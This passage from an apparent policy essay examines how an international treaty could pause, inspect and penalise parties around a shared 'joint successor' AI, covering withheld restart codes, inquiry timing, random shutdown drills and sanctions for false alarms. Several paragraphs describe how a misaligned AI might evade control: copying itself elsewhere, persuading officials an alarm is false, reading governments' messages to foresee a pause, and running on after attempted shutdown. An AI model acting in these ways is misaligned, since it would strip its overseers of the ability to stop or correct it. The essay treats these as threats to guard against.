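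The host countries may also refuse. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem as long as the economics work, and Kokotajlo says another country could take Canada's place.

The codes look more useful than the foreign sites for a settlement. If engineers designed the chips to restart when the codes returned, a party could pause the joint successor by withholding its code, without destroying anything.

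### When the alarm is true and delay helps the AI

Inquiries and waiting periods exist partly to catch liars, but if an alarm is true, they also give the joint successor more time to act, for example by copying itself to other computers or persuading officials that the claimant is lying. If screening took 30 days and a misaligned system had a 1% chance each day of getting permanently out of control, the chance of this happening before screening ended would be 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 26%. If the parties could switch the system off after three days, the chance would fall to about 3%.

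An opportunist can also argue that the danger is too urgent to wait for an investigation, and the more dangerous it says the AI is, the less time there seems to be to check. But urgent danger is a reason to stop the joint successor quickly, not to rush another AI back into operation. The parties might be able to switch the successor off in minutes, whereas even the faster country in the example needs six months to rebuild its own system. If an honest government may prepare openly while investigators work, a month's inquiry barely delays it. The inquiry mainly holds back a party that already has a system hidden and ready.

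How fast the parties may take a step should therefore depend mainly on how easily they can undo it.

| Step | How soon | How the parties could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing the shared AI | Within hours | Switch it back on |
| Returning to an earlier version | Within days | Restore the newer version from a sealed copy |
| Switching to a jointly built replacement | After months or years of work | Return to the old system, if they have kept it |
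| Reactivation by all parties | After the inquiry | Probably not at all |

Reactivation is hard to undo because the restarted programmes will make discoveries. Kokotajlo points out that governments can destroy computers but can't really uninvent algorithms. Davidson adds that a cheating party could copy its AI and research elsewhere before anyone reached the data centre.

Even a pause does some permanent harm if hospitals aren't ready for it. The parties could prepare by switching the joint successor off at random a few times a year. These drills would show which services couldn't cope without it, and they would make a real pause harder for the AI to anticipate. Governments would also need a way to send alarms that the joint successor can't read, because if it handles their ordinary messages, it could learn of an alarm before the ministers do.

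The worst case is a system that keeps running after the parties try to switch it off. They might have to cut the power, destroy the hardware, or use other AI systems to track down escaped copies. A sincere claimant would need its own AI quickly. The safest approach is probably for the parties to store a few older systems and release them to everyone at once, for defence only. Inspectors couldn't guarantee that nobody used them for anything else, and the older systems might be too weak to help.

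### What a party that acts alone should owe

A government that believes the shared AI is misaligned might not wait for permission to act, even if the treaty requires it. A ban on all emergency action would mainly restrain governments that keep their word. The clause could instead let any party take a few steps immediately and have the judges review them afterwards. For example, a party could withhold its code for 72 hours and disconnect its own power grid and armed forces from the joint successor. It would not be allowed to restart its own AI, or to damage another party's computers while the off switch still worked.

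In return, within hours the party should give the judges and the other parties the evidence it acted on and open its data centres to inspectors, who might discover a secret restart. If it kept the inspectors out, it should immediately lose its right to withhold the code.

The judges should ask whether the claimant was right and what it knew when it acted. If a government mistakes a failing disk for deliberate concealment and admits the error promptly, it shouldn't have to pay for the whole pause, or the next honest government will wait too long to raise an alarm. It should pay for the extra harm if it kept the system off after its evidence had been discredited. A government that forged the logs should pay for all the resulting harm. Being right about the AI shouldn't excuse a party that used the emergency to raid its rival's laboratories. The claimant shouldn't have a vote in the review,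 although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would give it one.

Suppose a party restarts its own AI anyway and its alarm turns out to be false. A fine may mean little to it by then, and if the judges order it to delete the AI, it can hide a copy. A better penalty would be to make it give every other party a working copy of that AI and the methods used to train it. This could undo much of the advantage it had gained over them. An honest party that restarted its AI only to protect itself would lose little by sharing it.

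The party might hand over an inferior version, so inspectors would have to compare the copy with the system the party was running. Sharing would also spread an AI that nobody had shown to be safe, so the other parties should test their copies in isolation and run them only if the offender refused to shut its own system down.
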